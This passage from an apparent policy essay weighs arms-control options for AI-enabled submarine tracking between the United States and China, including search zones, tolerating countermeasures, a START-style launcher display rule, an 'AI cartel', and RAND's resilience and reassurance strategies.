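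With a zone, a cheater would also know where to search. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines searching 3 million square kilometres had about a 10% chance of finding all five targets within 60 days. Confining the targets to 1 million square kilometres would raise that chance to about 74%, assuming nobody defended the zone. China would need its own ships and sensors to enforce the agreement. It could hear many intruders, but perhaps not the quietest American submarines.

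Geofencing might help with uncrewed vehicles, but satellite navigation does not work underwater. A submerged vehicle has to estimate its position, so the geofence might fail near its boundary.

#### Tolerating countermeasures

The leading state could accept its rival's roofs, decoys and larger submarine patrols without treating them as preparations for war. This requires the least trust, because the rival protects its own forces instead of relying on a promise. It also reduces both of the problems Patell and Guest raise, because a hidden missile stays hidden even if the leading state grows stronger or elects an aggressive president.

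Hiding missiles makes them harder to count, which could undermine other treaties. The 1991 START treaty dealt with this by letting each side ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open at their bases. Crews could then drive the launchers away. A similar rule would let the leading state count its rival's launchers without being able to follow them.

#### Military uses of AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same and are closely connected, so inspectors could not tell them apart without learning commercial and military secrets. For example, software that identifies trucks for a delivery company could be a starting point for identifying missile launchers.

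They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Marking systems in this way could work for drones, which inspectors can examine. It would help much less with tracking software, because a state that wanted to keep the software secret would leave it unmarked.

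### Why would the leading state sign?

Patell and Guest argue that even a state that expects to win the AI competition would benefit from limiting itself if that made a terrible war less likely. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

Whether this is a good bargain for the leading state depends on what it gives up. In the earlier illustration, a rival's fear of AI added a 0.3% risk of nuclear war over 20 years. If the leading state values avoiding nuclear war at 50, removing that risk is worth 0.15. If it values the rival's half share of the future at 5, it would refuse to give up a 20% chance of gaining that share, worth 1, but would give up a 2% chance, worth 0.1.

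A deal is therefore most attractive when the leading state doubts that its tracking will ever allow a disarming strike, but its rival is not so sure. The leading state would then be giving up little that it expected to have. Missile submarines may be such a case today. Stefanick and Sanchez both expect them to stay hidden, but a cautious government might still worry that they could be found.

The leading state may also be unsure of staying ahead. The United States is only months ahead of China, and an agreement to limit submarine tracking would protect American submarines if China took the lead. The United States would have less reason to sign if its lead grew, so waiting could make an agreement harder to reach.

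Shared dangers might give the two countries another reason to cooperate. Root's basic model ends in mutual sabotage, but Root finds that the risks of AI misuse, spread and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Those conditions would make agreements on AI safety easier, but might not make either country willing to limit its hunting for the other's submarines.

### Resilience or reassurance?

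Two proposals from RAND would reduce the danger without relying mainly on arms control. Under Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whichever country built it first, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

Mazarr gives reassurance a larger role. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and make society more resilient. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part and compares it to the secure retaliatory forces that kept the peace in the Cold War.

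Mueller argues in his own chapter that many ways of protecting an AI industry pose little threat to others. A spare data centre, for example, does not endanger a rival's submarines. But if American AI became too resilient to sabotage, China would lose one way of delaying the tracking it feared, and might rely more on launch on warning. Mueller recognises that a state cannot both maximise its protection and stay vulnerable to reassure its rival.

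The second part of Rideout's strategy could cause more alarm. If the United States developed defences against Chinese AI-enabled missiles, China might fear that those defences would also stop its retaliation. Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects would reassure a state that feared for its data centres, but not one that feared for its submarines. To reassure that state, either strategy would also need a limit on interceptors or a clear policy of leaving the state's countermeasures alone.

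The lagging state could also apply the logic of Rideout to its nuclear forces. It would assume that its rival might get AGI first and prepare its missiles to survive anyway. Mazarr expects AI's advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave time to prepare, at least against threats that take years to build.
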